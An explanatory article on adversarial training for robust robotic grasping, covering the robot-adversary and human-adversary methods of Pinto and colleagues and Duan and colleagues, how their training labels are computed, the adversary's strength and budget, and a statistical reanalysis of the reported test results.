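# Robot and human adversaries in training for robust grasping

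## Why a lifted object is a weak sign of a good grasp

Adversarial training teaches a robot to grasp objects by giving it an opponent. The robot being trained, called the protagonist, picks up an object, and an adversary tries to shake, pull or snatch it away. The adversary may be a second robot arm, a computer program or a person. A grasp that gives way scores lower than one that holds, so over many rounds the protagonist learns to choose firmer grasps. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) built the first such system they knew of, using the two arms of one robot as protagonist and adversary. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) later used a person as the adversary.

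Researchers have since searched for weak points in much larger robot systems. Most generalist policies, the models that control a robot over many tasks, are now vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for conditions under which a system fails or does harm, before others encounter them. An adversary that looks for a pull that will free a grasped object does this on a small scale, except that its findings go straight back into training.

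All of this work concerns disturbances, meaning any force, shake, pull or displacement applied to the robot or the object. A grasp is stable if it still holds the object after a disturbance, not only during the lift. Until 2016, the large grasping experiments measured only whether the robot lifted the object.

### Choosing a position and an angle

Suppose a robot arm picks up objects from a table. Its gripper has two parallel fingers that open and close like a vise, and it always comes down vertically. Three numbers then define a grasp: the coordinates x and y of the point on the table where the fingers close, and the angle θ the gripper turns to before it descends. The two fingers are interchangeable, so θ only needs to range from 0° to 180°. Roboticists call this a planar grasp. The robot has to choose the three numbers from a camera image, which doesn't directly show an object's weight,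 its friction or how its mass is distributed.

Earlier researchers built data sets by having people mark good grasp points on photographs. Pinto and Gupta (2015) objected to this method in *Supersizing Self-supervision*. Nobody can mark every spot where a gripper could hold an object, so a missing mark doesn't show that a spot is bad. People also mark the spots they would use themselves, such as the handle of a cup, though a gripper might hold the cup just as well elsewhere. The largest vision-based data set of the time held only about 1,000 images.

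Their alternative was self-supervision, in which the robot tries grasps and labels them using its own sensors. Each label is a number between 0 and 1 that tells the network during training how good the grasp was. They used a Baxter, a research robot with two arms. A camera on its head photographed a cluttered table, and software picked out the regions containing objects. The robot moved a hand to 25 cm above one of those regions and chose a point and an angle at random. It then reached down, closed the fingers, raised the hand by 20 cm and read the force sensor in the gripper. The grasp was labeled 1 if the gripper held an object and 0 if it was empty. People only switched the robot on and put objects on the table.

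Of 40,287 random grasp attempts, 3,245 succeeded, or about 8%. Later rounds and a test set brought the total to 50,567 attempts over about 700 robot hours.

The network trained on these tries scores possible grasps instead of outputting x, y and θ directly, because most objects allow many good grasps and a network that has to name a single best one learns poorly from such data. Pinto and Gupta cut the image into patches, each one and a half times as large as the gripper's fingertips appear in the image. The network takes one patch and returns 18 scores, for the angles 0°, 10° and so on up to 170°. Each score estimates how likely a grasp at the center of that patch, at that angle, is to succeed. The angles need separate scores because a pen, for example, is easy to grasp across its width but impossible to grasp along its length.

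Each real grasp attempt tests one angle at one place, so it labels one of the 18 angle scores, and training corrects only that score. To choose a grasp, the robot samples many image patches and executes the grasp with the highest score across all patches and angles. The patch gives x and y, and the score's position in the list gives the angle θ. The Baxter robot grasped and lifted 66% of new objects and 73% of familiar objects in new positions.

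In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google used more robots to collect more data. Between 6 and 14 arms ran at a time for two months and made about 800,000 grasp attempts. Their network scores movements rather than image patches. It takes the current camera image and a proposed motion of the gripper, and estimates the probability that making this motion and then closing the fingers will leave an object in the hand. The robot repeats the calculation two to five times a second, so it can correct its course. In 100 attempts on unfamiliar objects it failed 20% of the time, against 43% for a version that looked only once, before moving. More data also helped, as the failure rate over 30 grasps fell from 47.5% with roughly the first eighth of the attempts to 17.5% with all of them.

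Success again meant that the robot had lifted something. The robots counted a grasp as successful if their fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart. Because that check often missed thin objects, Levine and colleagues added a second one, in which the robot photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it held and compared the pictures.

### What the sensor misses

A gripper might lift a bottle by the very tip of its neck. The fingers stay apart and the force sensor registers an object, so the attempt gets a label of 1. A slight tug would free the bottle, but the attempt doesn't include one. A grasp around the bottle's middle also gets a 1, so the labels give the network no reason to prefer the second grasp.

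Pinto and colleagues criticize their own earlier work because its force sensor often led the system to count an unstable grasp as a good one. The earlier paper shows an example, a toy gun that slid out of the gripper after the grasp had counted as successful. Google's robots were exposed to the same problem because their flexible two-finger gripper coped well with odd shapes, but its loose grip was prone to slipping. Duan and colleagues say that the arm farm, despite its scale, could not tell stable grasps from unstable ones. In their own simulation, they show a bottle held so poorly that a push in almost any direction would dislodge it.

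A lift does test the grasp, because gravity and the arm's acceleration load it. A precarious grip will fail on some tries, so its average label will be lower than a firm grip's. But the load is gentle and always comes from the same direction. The data never include a sideways pull or a twist, so a grasp that is weak only against those will score as well as one with no weakness. The number of such grasps depends on how hard one tests. When Pinto and colleagues shook about 2,400 grasps that had passed, with the gripper at a fifth of its full force, about 500 came loose.

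### Why calculation did not settle the matter

An engineer might instead calculate the strength of a grasp from mechanics, without tugging on the object. Ferrari and Canny proposed the standard measure, ε, in 1992. Each finger can press inward on the object's surface, and friction lets it also push sideways with up to μ times the inward force, where μ is the friction coefficient. These forces can also exert torques about the object's center of mass. The grasp wrench space is the set of all combinations of force and torque that the contacts can produce with a fixed total amount of pressing. It has six dimensions, three for force and three for torque. If zero lies strictly inside this region, the grasp has force closure, meaning that the fingers can in principle counter a small push or twist from any direction. The measure ε is the radius of the largest ball around zero that fits inside the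 region. It corresponds to the smallest disturbance that could defeat the grasp, so a larger ε should mean a firmer hold.

In *Human-Guided Grasp Measures Improve Grasp Robustness on Physical Robot*, Balasubramanian, Xu and colleagues (2010) compared computer-planned and human-guided grasps on a real three-fingered hand. GraspIt!, a widely used planning program, searched for the best grasps of nine everyday objects, including a wine glass, a phone and a coil of wire. Seven people also physically guided the robot's arm and hand into grasps of the same objects. The robot then repeated each grasp five times, lifting the object and swinging it through four continuous circles. An attempt counted as a success if the object was still in the hand at the end.

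The grasps that people had chosen for lifting survived the shaking in 91% of trials, compared with 77% for the program's grasps. The program's grasps had a higher average ε, 0.19 against 0.10, so by that calculation they should have done better.

The comparison slightly favored the people, who could lift and shake the arm before accepting a grasp, although they rejected fewer than one in twenty. The program did better than the people on a one-liter bottle (65% against 40%) but far worse on the coil of wire (32% against 95%). The main difference between the two groups was wrist alignment, which ε does not measure. People lined up the wrist with the object's long axis or at right angles to it, missing by about 5° on average, while the program's grasps were about 23° off. The 14 program grasps that happened to be well aligned survived 93% of the time. Pinto and colleagues cite the fuller article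 on the method, *Physical Human Interactive Guidance* (2012), when they write that computed measures of stability break down under shaking.

*Data-Driven Grasp Synthesis*, a survey of the field by Bohg, Morales and colleagues (2013), considered this result alongside two other studies with similar findings and concluded that the classic measures are poor predictors of success in the real world. The survey explained that researchers had often treated force closure as if it were stability. Force closure establishes that the fingers can hold the object in balance, while stability depends on what happens once something disturbs that balance. Another source of error is that the calculation assumes rigid bodies, known friction and exact finger positions, and a robot in a kitchen has none of these.

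The measures do carry some information. *Grasp success prediction with quality metrics* (2018) gave several of them to a learned classifier, which predicted grasp outcomes with a 76% success rate. That is useful but not good enough to replace a trial. ε alone did less well in *FIRMGrasp* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026), which scored 1,599 grasps by two many-fingered hands and measured how often ε ranked a successful grasp above a failed one. The figure was 0.67 for picking the object up and 0.53 for surviving a shake, where chance would give 0.5. Replacing the single assumed friction value with an average over the slippery end of the plausible range raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.63. Both versions predicted the lift better than the shake, which is some evidence that the two tests require different things of a grasp.

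Omissions in computed grasp measures affect learning as well as planning. *Predicting grasp success in the real world* notes that researchers often use these measures to label artificial grasps for training. A network trained on such labels inherits the same omissions.

### An opponent as the source of harder examples

Pinto and colleagues addressed this problem by having an opponent attack each grasp that lifts the object. The network then trains on the result, with a lower label for grasps that the opponent breaks.

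They relate this to hard-example mining, the practice of training on cases that a model gets wrong instead of adding more that it already gets right. Face detection researchers used it in the 1990s, and Pinto and Gupta had also used a form of it. After a first round of training on random tries, they had the robot favor grasps that the network rated highly, then gave those tries three times the weight in the next round. Any failure among them was a grasp that the network had rated too highly. About 2,000 such tries raised its accuracy at predicting outcomes on unseen objects from 76.9% to 79.3%, a larger gain than 20,000 random tries had produced. Later gains were small, and accuracy was 79.5% after three rounds.

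Hard example mining relies on labels to find the model's mistakes. When a robot lifts a bottle by the tip of its neck, the grasp has a label of 1 and a predicted score near 1, so it never appears as a mistake, however many times the robot repeats it. Once an adversary pulls the bottle free, the label drops and the grasp becomes a hard example. Ordinary mining also selects examples by the size of the model's error, whereas in Pinto and colleagues' system a second network learns which attack is most likely to succeed, and its choices change as the protagonist improves.

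However, a second arm that attacks grasps makes none of its own, so showing that adversarial training beats a single robot training alone would prove little. The fair comparison is with two robots that both collect grasps and pool their data.

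## The grasping game and the training labels it produces

An attack on a grasp affects the robot's later choices only through the grasp's training label. Pinto and colleagues use a robot as the adversary, and Duan and colleagues use a person. The two groups compute the label by different rules, but both rules come from the same description of grasping as a two-player game.

### The game

The protagonist's network has adjustable weights Wᵖ and uses an image of the table to choose a grasp uᵖ. The adversary's network has weights Wᵃ and uses an image of the grasped object to choose an attack uᵃ. Each player has a loss, a number that training tries to make small. The protagonist's loss Lᵖ is 0 if it lifts the object and 1 if it doesn't. The adversary's loss Lᵃ is 0 if the attack dislodges the object and 1 if the object stays in the gripper. Pinto and colleagues look for the weights that solve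 this problem:

min over Wᵖ of [ Lᵖ(uᵖ) − α · min over Wᵃ of Lᵃ(uᵃ) ]

The inner minimum gives the weights with which the adversary fails least often, and so the best attack it can learn against the protagonist's current grasps. The adversary's loss is subtracted, so a larger loss makes the whole bracket smaller. The outer minimum therefore favors grasps that both lift the object and withstand the best available attack. The adversary weight α sets how much withstanding the attack counts relative to lifting the object.

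The bracket's value for each outcome shows what the protagonist is trained to achieve. If the protagonist lifts the object and the attack fails, the bracket equals 0 − α, its lowest possible value. If it lifts the object and then loses it, the bracket equals 0. If it never lifts the object, the adversary has nothing to attack, and the formula doesn't specify Lᵃ. Setting Lᵃ to 1 is natural because the adversary hasn't succeeded, and the bracket then equals 1 − α. Subtracting each value from 1 − α gives a score where higher is better: 1 for a grasp that holds, 1 − α for a grasp that lifts the object and then loses it, and 0 for a failed grasp.

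Pinto and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. The two loss functions don't quite cancel as written, because the protagonist's depends on lifting the object and the adversary's doesn't. This is harmless in practice because the adversary moves after the lift, when Lᵖ is already fixed, so its best attack would also maximize the whole bracket. Duan and colleagues write the game as zero-sum from the start. The robot tries to maximize the reward r = Rᴿ − α·Rᴴ and the person tries to minimize it, where Rᴿ is 1 for a successful grasp and Rᴴ is 1 if the person gets the object. Duan and colleagues describe this as a game with incomplete information, since the robot doesn't know how the object will move or how the person will choose.

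Each round consists of one grasp and one attack. The protagonist can't tighten its grip or shift its fingers in response to a pull, so it can defend itself only by choosing a good grasp beforehand. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) applies the same structure to robots that learn by trial and reward, because engineers train a robot first and expose it to an uncertain world afterward.

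A game like this would be easy to solve if the players knew all the probabilities. For each grasp, let g be the probability that it lifts the object and d the probability that the best attack then dislodges it. The grasp's average score is g × (1 − α × d), and the protagonist should choose the grasp with the highest average. For an unfamiliar object, the robot knows neither g nor d, so it has to learn to estimate them from images.

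### The order of training

An adversary can only learn when it has a successful grasp to attack. Random grasps succeed about 8% of the time, so an adversary that joined at the beginning would have nothing to attack in more than nine rounds out of ten. Pinto and colleagues therefore train the protagonist alone first, on random grasps with labels from the force sensor.

The robot then grasps objects with the trained network and attacks each successful grasp with a random move from a fixed list. These attacks are the adversary's first training data. Its network receives the part of the image around the grasp, rotated so that the fingers always lie the same way, and estimates the probability that each move on the list will dislodge the object. An attack is labeled 1 if it frees the object and 0 if it doesn't. As with the grasp angles, each attempt tests only one move and so corrects only one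 estimate. Pinto and colleagues then retrain the protagonist on the same grasps, now with labels that take the adversary's estimates into account.

From then on, the two networks take turns. The protagonist samples grasps, favoring those with high scores, and the adversary attacks each successful one with the move it scores highest. The adversary's network trains on the new data before the protagonist's does, because the protagonist's labels depend on the adversary's estimates.

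The adversary has to keep learning because the robot being trained can overfit to one that never changes. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) warn of this in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper on simulated walking and balancing robots. In grasping, an adversary that always pulled upward would reward grasps that resist an upward pull, even if they gave way easily to a sideways one.

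Duan and colleagues also start from a network that has learned to grasp without an opponent, so that the person has something to attack. They don't need a stage of random attacks, because a person looking at the grasp already has some idea of which way the object will come loose.

### Two rules for the label

In the table below, d̂ is the highest dislodging probability that the adversary's network predicts for the grasp, over all the moves on its list.

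| What happens | Robot adversary (2016) | Human adversary (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| The grasp fails | 0 | 0 |
| The grasp lifts the object and the attack fails | 1 − α × d̂ | 1 |
| The grasp lifts the object and the attack frees it | 1 − α × d̂ | 1 − α |

With a robot adversary, the label for a successful grasp is the same whether or not the attack works. The outcome of the attack trains the adversary's network, and the protagonist's label comes from that network's predictions. Each attack tests only one move, but the predictions cover every move on the list and draw on attacks against similar grasps. The label is therefore an estimate of the worst case.

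The estimate of how easily the adversary can dislodge an object is only as good as the adversary's network. The highest of several uncertain estimates also tends to be too high. Suppose 15 moves each have a true dislodging probability of 0.2, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then average about 0.37, and the grasp will look weaker than it is. Further training corrects this kind of mistake, because the adversary tries the overrated move and it fails more often than predicted. If the network underrates a move that would work, the mistake can last much longer, because the adversary doesn't choose that move and gets no new evidence about it.

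Duan and colleagues use the observed outcome instead because their robot can detect only whether the person got the object, not what the person expected. This avoids prediction errors, but a single outcome is a crude measure. A firm grasp that gives way once in ten attacks receives the same 1 − α on that occasion as one that always gives way, and only repeated attempts can distinguish the two. The label also depends on which pull the person chooses. If the person always chooses the best pull, the labels average g × (1 − α × d), which is also the average of the predicted labels when the adversary's network is accurate.

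### Why the network learns the average label

Both groups train the protagonist with binary cross-entropy. If a try has label y and the network predicted p, the loss is

−[ y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) ]

The loss is smallest when p equals y, but when similar grasps receive different labels, no single prediction can match them all. Because the loss is linear in y, the average loss over many tries depends on the labels only through their mean, m. Its slope with respect to p is −m/p + (1 − m)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = m. The curve bends upward everywhere, so this is the minimum. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) derives the same result for labels that are either 0 or 1, and *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on VLA models, proves it for any number of possible outcomes.

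With enough data, the network's score for a grasp approaches the average label of all the grasps that look like it. The robot chooses the grasp with the highest score, so an attack changes its behavior only if it changes the order of these averages.

### A bottle with two possible grasps

Suppose a robot can hold a bottle by the neck or around the middle. The neck grasp lifts the bottle in 90% of tries and the middle grasp in 80%. An adversary's best pull frees the bottle from the neck grasp with probability 0.9 and from the middle grasp with probability 0.2. Without an adversary, the average labels are 0.9 and 0.8, and the robot learns to grasp the neck.

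If a person attacks every successful grasp with the best pull and α = 0.5, then of 100 neck grasps, 10 fail and score 0, 81 lift the bottle but lose it and score 0.5 each, and 9 hold and score 1. The average is 0.495. Of 100 middle grasps, 20 fail, 16 lose the bottle and 64 hold, which averages 0.72. The middle grasp now has the higher score, although it lifts the bottle less often.

The two grasps tie at α ≈ 0.15, where 0.9 × (1 − 0.9α) equals 0.8 × (1 − 0.2α). The middle grasp scores higher at any larger α.

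The average label g × (1 − α × d) is also the probability that the grasp succeeds if the robot faces the best attack on a fraction α of attempts and is undisturbed on the rest. In this example, the middle grasp is the better choice if the robot will face the best pull more than about 15% of the time. When α = 0 the adversary has no influence, and when α = 1 losing the object is as bad as never having lifted it. A weight above 1 could produce negative labels, which cross-entropy can't use. Neither Pinto and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues report the value of α they used, so we can't tell how large a difference in stability would outweigh a given difference in lifting in their labels.

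The blend also hides some information. At α = 0.5, a grasp that lifts the object half the time and then never loses it averages 0.5, and so does a grasp that always lifts the object and always loses it. The network will score them equally, and its output won't show that the first needs better aim and the second a better place to hold.

### Why the attack has to be targeted

In the example so far, the adversary always found the best pull. Suppose instead that it picks at random from six directions, only one of which can free the bottle from either grasp. The chance of losing the bottle then falls to a sixth of what it was, to 0.15 for the neck and about 0.03 for the middle.

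| | Chance of lifting | Average label, best pull | Average label, random pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck grasp | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.83 |
| Middle grasp | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

With random pulls and α = 0.5, the neck grasp still ranks higher. The ranking would reverse only if α exceeded about 0.92. Five of every six pulls are in directions that both grasps withstand, which makes the neck grasp look firmer than it is.

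How much this matters depends on the grasp. If two of the six directions could free the bottle, random pulls would put the middle grasp barely ahead, at 0.773 against 0.765. If all six could, random and targeted pulls would give identical labels. Duan and colleagues saw both extremes in simulation. Almost any push would dislodge the badly held bottle, while several grasps of a stick failed only when someone pushed along its length.

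Random attacks succeed even less often when the adversary has many moves to choose from. Pinto and colleagues gave their adversary 15 ways to shake an object and 36 ways to snatch it. If only one of the 36 snatches could free the bottle from the neck grasp, and it worked with probability 0.9, a random snatch would succeed 2.5% of the time.

Random attacks can still supply the data for a targeted label. The adversary's network learns from them which moves tend to work, and the label then uses the network's highest prediction. Pinto and colleagues produce the protagonist's first adversarial labels this way, before the adversary has deliberately chosen any attacks. Duan and colleagues' rule has no such step, so when the pull is random, the label is based on that random pull.

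*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) varies an adversary's strength on a continuous scale from random to perfectly targeted attacks. The adversary chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ). A very high temperature τ makes every move equally likely, and a value near zero makes the adversary always pick the best one. If the payoff is the chance of freeing the bottle, then at τ = 1 the adversary finds the neck grasp's weak direction about a third of the time, and the average labels are 0.77 for the neck and 0.78 for the middle. At τ = 0.3 it finds that direction 80% of the time, and the labels are 0.58 and 0.78. An imperfect attacker can therefore correct the ranking, but the margin is small unless it usually finds the weak direction.

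### The adversary's budget

The probability d depends on where and how hard the adversary may pull. The adversary's budget is the limit on what it may do, such as a maximum force or a list of permitted moves. The budget determines how often the protagonist loses the object, and α sets the penalty for each loss.

If the pull is too weak to free the bottle from either grasp, the average labels stay at 0.9 and 0.8 for any α, and the robot learns nothing about stability. If the pull always frees the bottle, the labels at α = 0.5 become 0.45 and 0.40, so the neck grasp still ranks first. An adversary that always wins scales every label down by the same factor, so the grasps are still ranked by lifting rate, except at α = 1, where every label is 0 and there is no ranking. The labels carry information about stability only when the attack defeats some grasps much more often than others.

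In their 2017 simulations, Pinto and colleagues treated the adversary's maximum force as a setting of the training method. Zero force is ordinary training, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing its task. Duan and colleagues chose the force for each object so that a pull would break an unstable grasp but not a stable one. This puts the force in the useful range, but it also means that the experimenters decided in advance how firm a grasp had to be. The 2016 robot experiments instead adjusted the balance by weakening the protagonist's grip while the adversary attacked.

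An excessive budget can do more damage in tasks that take many steps, because an early disturbance affects every later step. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that for a robot that is hard to stabilize, it's easier to train a powerful adversary than a stable controller, and that this mismatch can make the controller less robust. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, also limit how often the adversary attacks. They penalize each attack, which encourages the adversary to attack mainly when the robot is vulnerable.

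The right strength may also differ from moment to moment. *Reward-Preserving Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground but can't cross a narrow bridge under the same disturbance. If there is no other route, the robot can't learn anything from the attempt. The paper's method scales each attack so that the robot can still achieve a fixed share of the gap between worst-case and undisturbed performance.

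The equivalent in grasping would be to pull gently on a slippery bar of soap and hard on a mug, or to pull harder as the protagonist improves. Duan and colleagues matched the force to the object by hand, with one force per object. Pinto and colleagues used the same frequency and amplitude for every shake. Neither group made the disturbance stronger as the grasps got better.

### What the theory does not guarantee

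An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If both networks had accurate estimates for every grasp and every move, the protagonist would choose the grasp with the highest g × (1 − α × d), the adversary would respond with its best attack, and the two would be at an equilibrium. In practice, the networks learn their estimates from limited data, and the method doesn't guarantee that alternating training will reach this equilibrium and stay there. Pinto and colleagues stopped training when the networks reached a minimum accuracy on their training data, but the networks could fit the data that well and still be far from an equilibrium.

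Reddi and colleagues note that alternating training doesn't ensure convergence, though it often performs well in practice. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) show in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that it can destabilize even a simple linear system. That result concerns continuous control, where a small error can grow over time, so it doesn't carry over directly to a game of one grasp and one attack.

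A more immediate risk for grasping is an adversary that stops improving. If its network no longer finds the attacks that would work, its predicted probabilities fall and the protagonist's labels rise, just as they would if the grasps had become firmer. Because the labels alone can't show which has happened, the grasps need a separate test with disturbances that don't come from the adversary being trained.

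Even a perfect adversary would test a grasp only against the moves it is allowed to make. In Duan and colleagues' study, people could pull the object in six straight directions but could not twist it. A grasp that resists all six pulls but gives way to a light twist would keep the highest possible label, and more training wouldn't lower it. The calculated measure ε, though flawed, does take twists into account. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found a related weakness even within the permitted moves. Newly trained adversaries with the same kinds of moves easily defeated simulated robots that had trained against a single adversary.

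## Experiments on a real robot: a second arm shakes and snatches

Pinto and colleagues ran the grasping game on a Baxter, the type of two-armed robot that had collected the random grasps of 2015, and presented the results at ICRA, a large robotics conference, in May 2017. Their adversary tried to shake the object loose or snatch it away. Only the snatch needed a second arm. In a shake, the arm that had made the grasp moved its own hand, and the adversary was the network that chose the movement.

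### The two attacks

To shake an object, the arm first turned the hand to one of five orientations and then moved it back and forth along one of three directions, which gave the adversary 15 moves. Every shake had a frequency of 2 Hz and an amplitude of 25 mm. If the motion was a smooth oscillation, its peak acceleration was 0.025 × (2π × 2)² ≈ 3.9 m/s², or about 40% of gravity. A vertical shake would then have loaded the fingers with at most 1.4 times the object's weight, and a horizontal one with at most about 1.08 times. Turning the hand may have mattered as much as the shaking, because it changed the direction in which the weight pulled on the fingers.

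These forces are mild, and Pinto and colleagues helped the adversary by weakening the hand's grip. Baxter's fingers can grip with up to 35 N, but they gripped with 7 N during the adversarial rounds. Maximum friction is proportional to grip force, so this cut the fingers' holding power to a fifth, a much larger effect than that of any shake on the list.

In a snatch, the robot's other hand pushed its open fingers onto the held object, closed them and pulled. The adversary chose one of nine points on the object and one of four angles, for 36 possible moves. It did not control the arm that held the object.

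The protagonist and both adversaries used the same type of network, a slightly smaller version of the image-recognition network AlexNet. They differed only in the number of outputs, with 18 for grasp angles, 15 for shakes and 36 for snatches. The lower layers had first been trained to recognize objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Pinto and Gupta had found that this pretraining raised accuracy on unseen objects from 64.6% to 76.9%. The adversaries probably needed it even more, since they had far less training data.

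### The training data

The protagonist started from the 40,000 random grasps of the earlier study. It trained for three rounds against the shaking adversary, then two more against the snatching adversary.

| Stage | Grasps tried | Object lifted | Attack freed the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grasps from 2015 | 40,000 | about 3,200 | no attack |
| Shaking, three rounds | 9,000 | 2,400 | 500 |
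| Snatching, two rounds | 2,000 | 700 | 200 |

The robot lifted the object in 27% of the tries with shaking and 35% of those with snatching. Pinto and colleagues attributed the low rates to exploration, because in training the robot sampled grasps in proportion to their predicted scores instead of always taking the best one. The weak grip probably also caused some lifts to fail. Even so, the adversarial rounds produced 3,100 successful grasps from 11,000 tries, nearly as many as the 40,000 random tries did.

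Shakes freed 21% of the lifted objects and snatches freed 29%. The protagonist can learn from attacks of that strength, since they defeat some grasps and not others. But these totals combine the first, random attacks with the later, learned ones, so they don't show whether the adversary improved. Pinto and colleagues don't report the two success rates separately, though comparing them would have been the most direct evidence that the adversary had learned where grasps are weak.

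The adversary also had little training data. If the attacks were spread evenly, there were about 160 examples of each shake and fewer than 20 of each snatch. Since the protagonist's label uses the highest of the 36 predictions, the labels from the snatching rounds were probably noisy.

Pinto and colleagues also trained a baseline network on 56,000 grasps with no adversary. This total included 16,000 extra grasps to represent what a second robot might have collected if it had been grasping too. The baseline saw about 5,000 more grasps than the final adversarial network.

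### Ten new objects

The test used ten objects the robot had never seen, including soft, heavy and awkwardly shaped ones. Each network had ten tries at each object, and a try succeeded if the robot lifted the object 30 cm off the table.

Pinto and colleagues ran this test under two conditions. In the first, the fingers were bare and gripped with 7 N, as in the adversarial rounds, and the robot scored 128 image patches before choosing a grasp. In the second, the fingers had a rubber covering and gripped with full force, and the robot scored ten times as many patches.

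They report success counts without intervals. The last column of the table below adds 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of how far a success rate might be off by chance. For a success rate p over n tries, the ends of the interval are

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of research on robot hands, uses this formula because it never gives values outside 0 to 100% and still works when every try succeeds or every try fails.

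| Grip in the test | Training | Successes in 100 tries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No adversary | 47 | 38–57% |
| Weak | Shaking, round 1 | 43 | 34–53% |
| Weak | Shaking, round 2 | 52 | 42–62% |
| Weak | Shaking, round 3 | 58 | 48–67% |
| Weak | Shaking, then snatching, round 1 | 55 | 45–64% |
| Weak | Shaking, then snatching, round 2 | 65 | 55–74% |
| Full | No adversary | 68 | 58–76% |
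| Full | Shaking | 80 | 71–87% |
| Full | Shaking, then snatching | 82 | 73–88% |

The baseline was a reasonable comparison for the new method. With full grip it lifted 68% of the objects, close to the 66% that Pinto and Gupta had measured in 150 tries with other new objects and a lower lift of 20 cm.

Results differ greatly between objects, which the totals do not show. The next table gives the successes in ten tries for the baseline and for the last network of each adversarial stage.

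| Object | Weak grip: no adversary | Weak: shaking | Weak: snatching | Full grip: no adversary | Full: shaking | Full: snatching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis pack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand tool | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Water gun 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Slingy box | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plush toy | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Turtle toy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
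| Water gun 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Soap bottle | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Foam bottle | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Results for the two water guns improved under both conditions. With full grip, they account for 8 of the 12 successes that shaking added overall. Because the two are presumably similar in shape, they are weaker evidence about objects in general than two unrelated objects would be. Successes on the plush toy rose from 2 to 6 with full grip but barely changed with weak grip. Successes on the hand tool fell from 10 to 6 with full grip and by one with weak grip.

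Four objects couldn't show any benefit with full grip, because the baseline already lifted them every time. One of these was the ring toy, which none of the six networks lifted with weak grip. Pinto and colleagues don't explain this, but 7 N was most likely too little force to hold it wherever the fingers closed. If so, its weak-grip result adds ten tries to the total but doesn't help show which network chooses better grasps.

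### How much of the difference could be chance

Suppose first that all 100 tries in each condition are independent. With full grip, training against shaking then raised the success rate by 12 points, a borderline result (95% interval about 0 to 24 points, p = 0.053). Training against both snatching and shaking raised it by 14 points, with an interval from 2 to 26. The two adversarial networks succeeded 80% and 82% of the time, and detecting a true difference that small with 80% power would take about 6,000 tries per network, not 100. Detecting a difference between 68% and 80% would take about 210.

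*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the same calculation to estimate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent tries per policy. It adds that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend a different way of stating such uncertainty. They start by treating every success rate as equally likely, update on the counts, and calculate the probability that the policy that did worse is really the better one. For 68 against 80 successes in 100 tries each, that probability is about 3%. This makes the result look stronger than "borderline", but the calculation also assumes that the tries are independent.

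The 100 tries weren't independent evidence of how well a network would grasp new objects. A network that has learned where to grip the soap bottle will probably lift it ten times out of ten, and the tenth lift is little evidence of how it would do with a teapot. The effective number of observations is somewhere between the ten objects and the 100 tries.

A cautious analysis treats each object as one observation. All the networks were tested on the same ten objects, so the analysis can use the change in each object's score, which cancels out differences in difficulty between objects. With full grip, training against shaking raised the scores by an average of 1.2 successes in ten, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −8 to +32 percentage points after training against shaking and from −5 to +33 after training against snatching, so both intervals include zero.

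The evidence for improvement is stronger with the weak grip. Between the baseline and the final snatching round, seven objects gained successes, two stayed the same and the hand tool lost one. The success rate rose from 47% to 65%, an average gain of 18 points with an interval from 4 to 32. By this analysis, this is the only comparison between a final network and its baseline that clearly exceeds chance. After shaking alone, the network's success rate was 58%, and the interval for its gain over the baseline runs from −1 to +23.

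The scores for single objects are very weak evidence, because each comes from only ten trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, gives Wilson intervals for the true success rate in ten-trial experiments, which run from 31% to 83% for six successes and from 72% to 100% for ten. The hand tool's fall from 10 to 6 and the tennis pack's rise from 6 to 10 could therefore both be chance. Even the largest change with full grip, the second water gun's rise from 3 to 8, gives p = 0.07 in Fisher's exact test. *RoboLab* (2026), which describes a simulated benchmark with ten runs per task, treats scores for single tasks as coarse indicators for the same reason and bases its results on the totals.

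The tennis pack shows how unstable these scores can be. The baseline network lifted it 10 times out of 10 with weak, bare fingers but only 6 times with strong, rubber-covered ones, although a firmer hand shouldn't make a grasp worse. The larger number of image patches may have led the network to choose a different spot, something may have differed between the two test sessions, or it may have been luck. The tennis pack accounts for 4 of the 12 points that shaking gained with full grip, but only because the baseline did worse with full grip than in the harder test.

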